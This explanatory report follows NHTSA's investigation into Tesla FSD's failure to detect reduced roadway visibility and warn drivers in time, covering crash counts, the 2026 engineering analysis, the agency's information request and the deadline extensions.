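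NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It now describes the problem as a failure of the monitor, FSD's "degradation detection system", to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

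NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor and the perception system failed together. A late alert leaves the driver little chance of avoiding a crash, because at 20 metres per second, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car in the braking task needs about 65 metres to stop.

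NHTSA has said only that the available data "raise concerns" that both the original and the updated detection system fail in glare and airborne obscurants. Tesla began developing the update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

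Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a missed-detection rate, because the count excludes every drive on which FSD gave a timely warning. The count may also be missing crashes, since Tesla described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA asks for the figures needed to assess the monitor: how long the system takes, once an obscurity comes into view, to recognise it, alert the driver and disengage, and the numbers of correct and incorrect detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether efforts to reduce false alarms affected the rate of missed detections. Tesla also has to confirm or correct several public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate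 in all conditions", which would leave the monitor with no limit to enforce if it described the intended domain.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the one on false alarms, to 23 September. It kept the August deadline for the response times and for the error counts of two versions of the detection system. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after 13 October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis.
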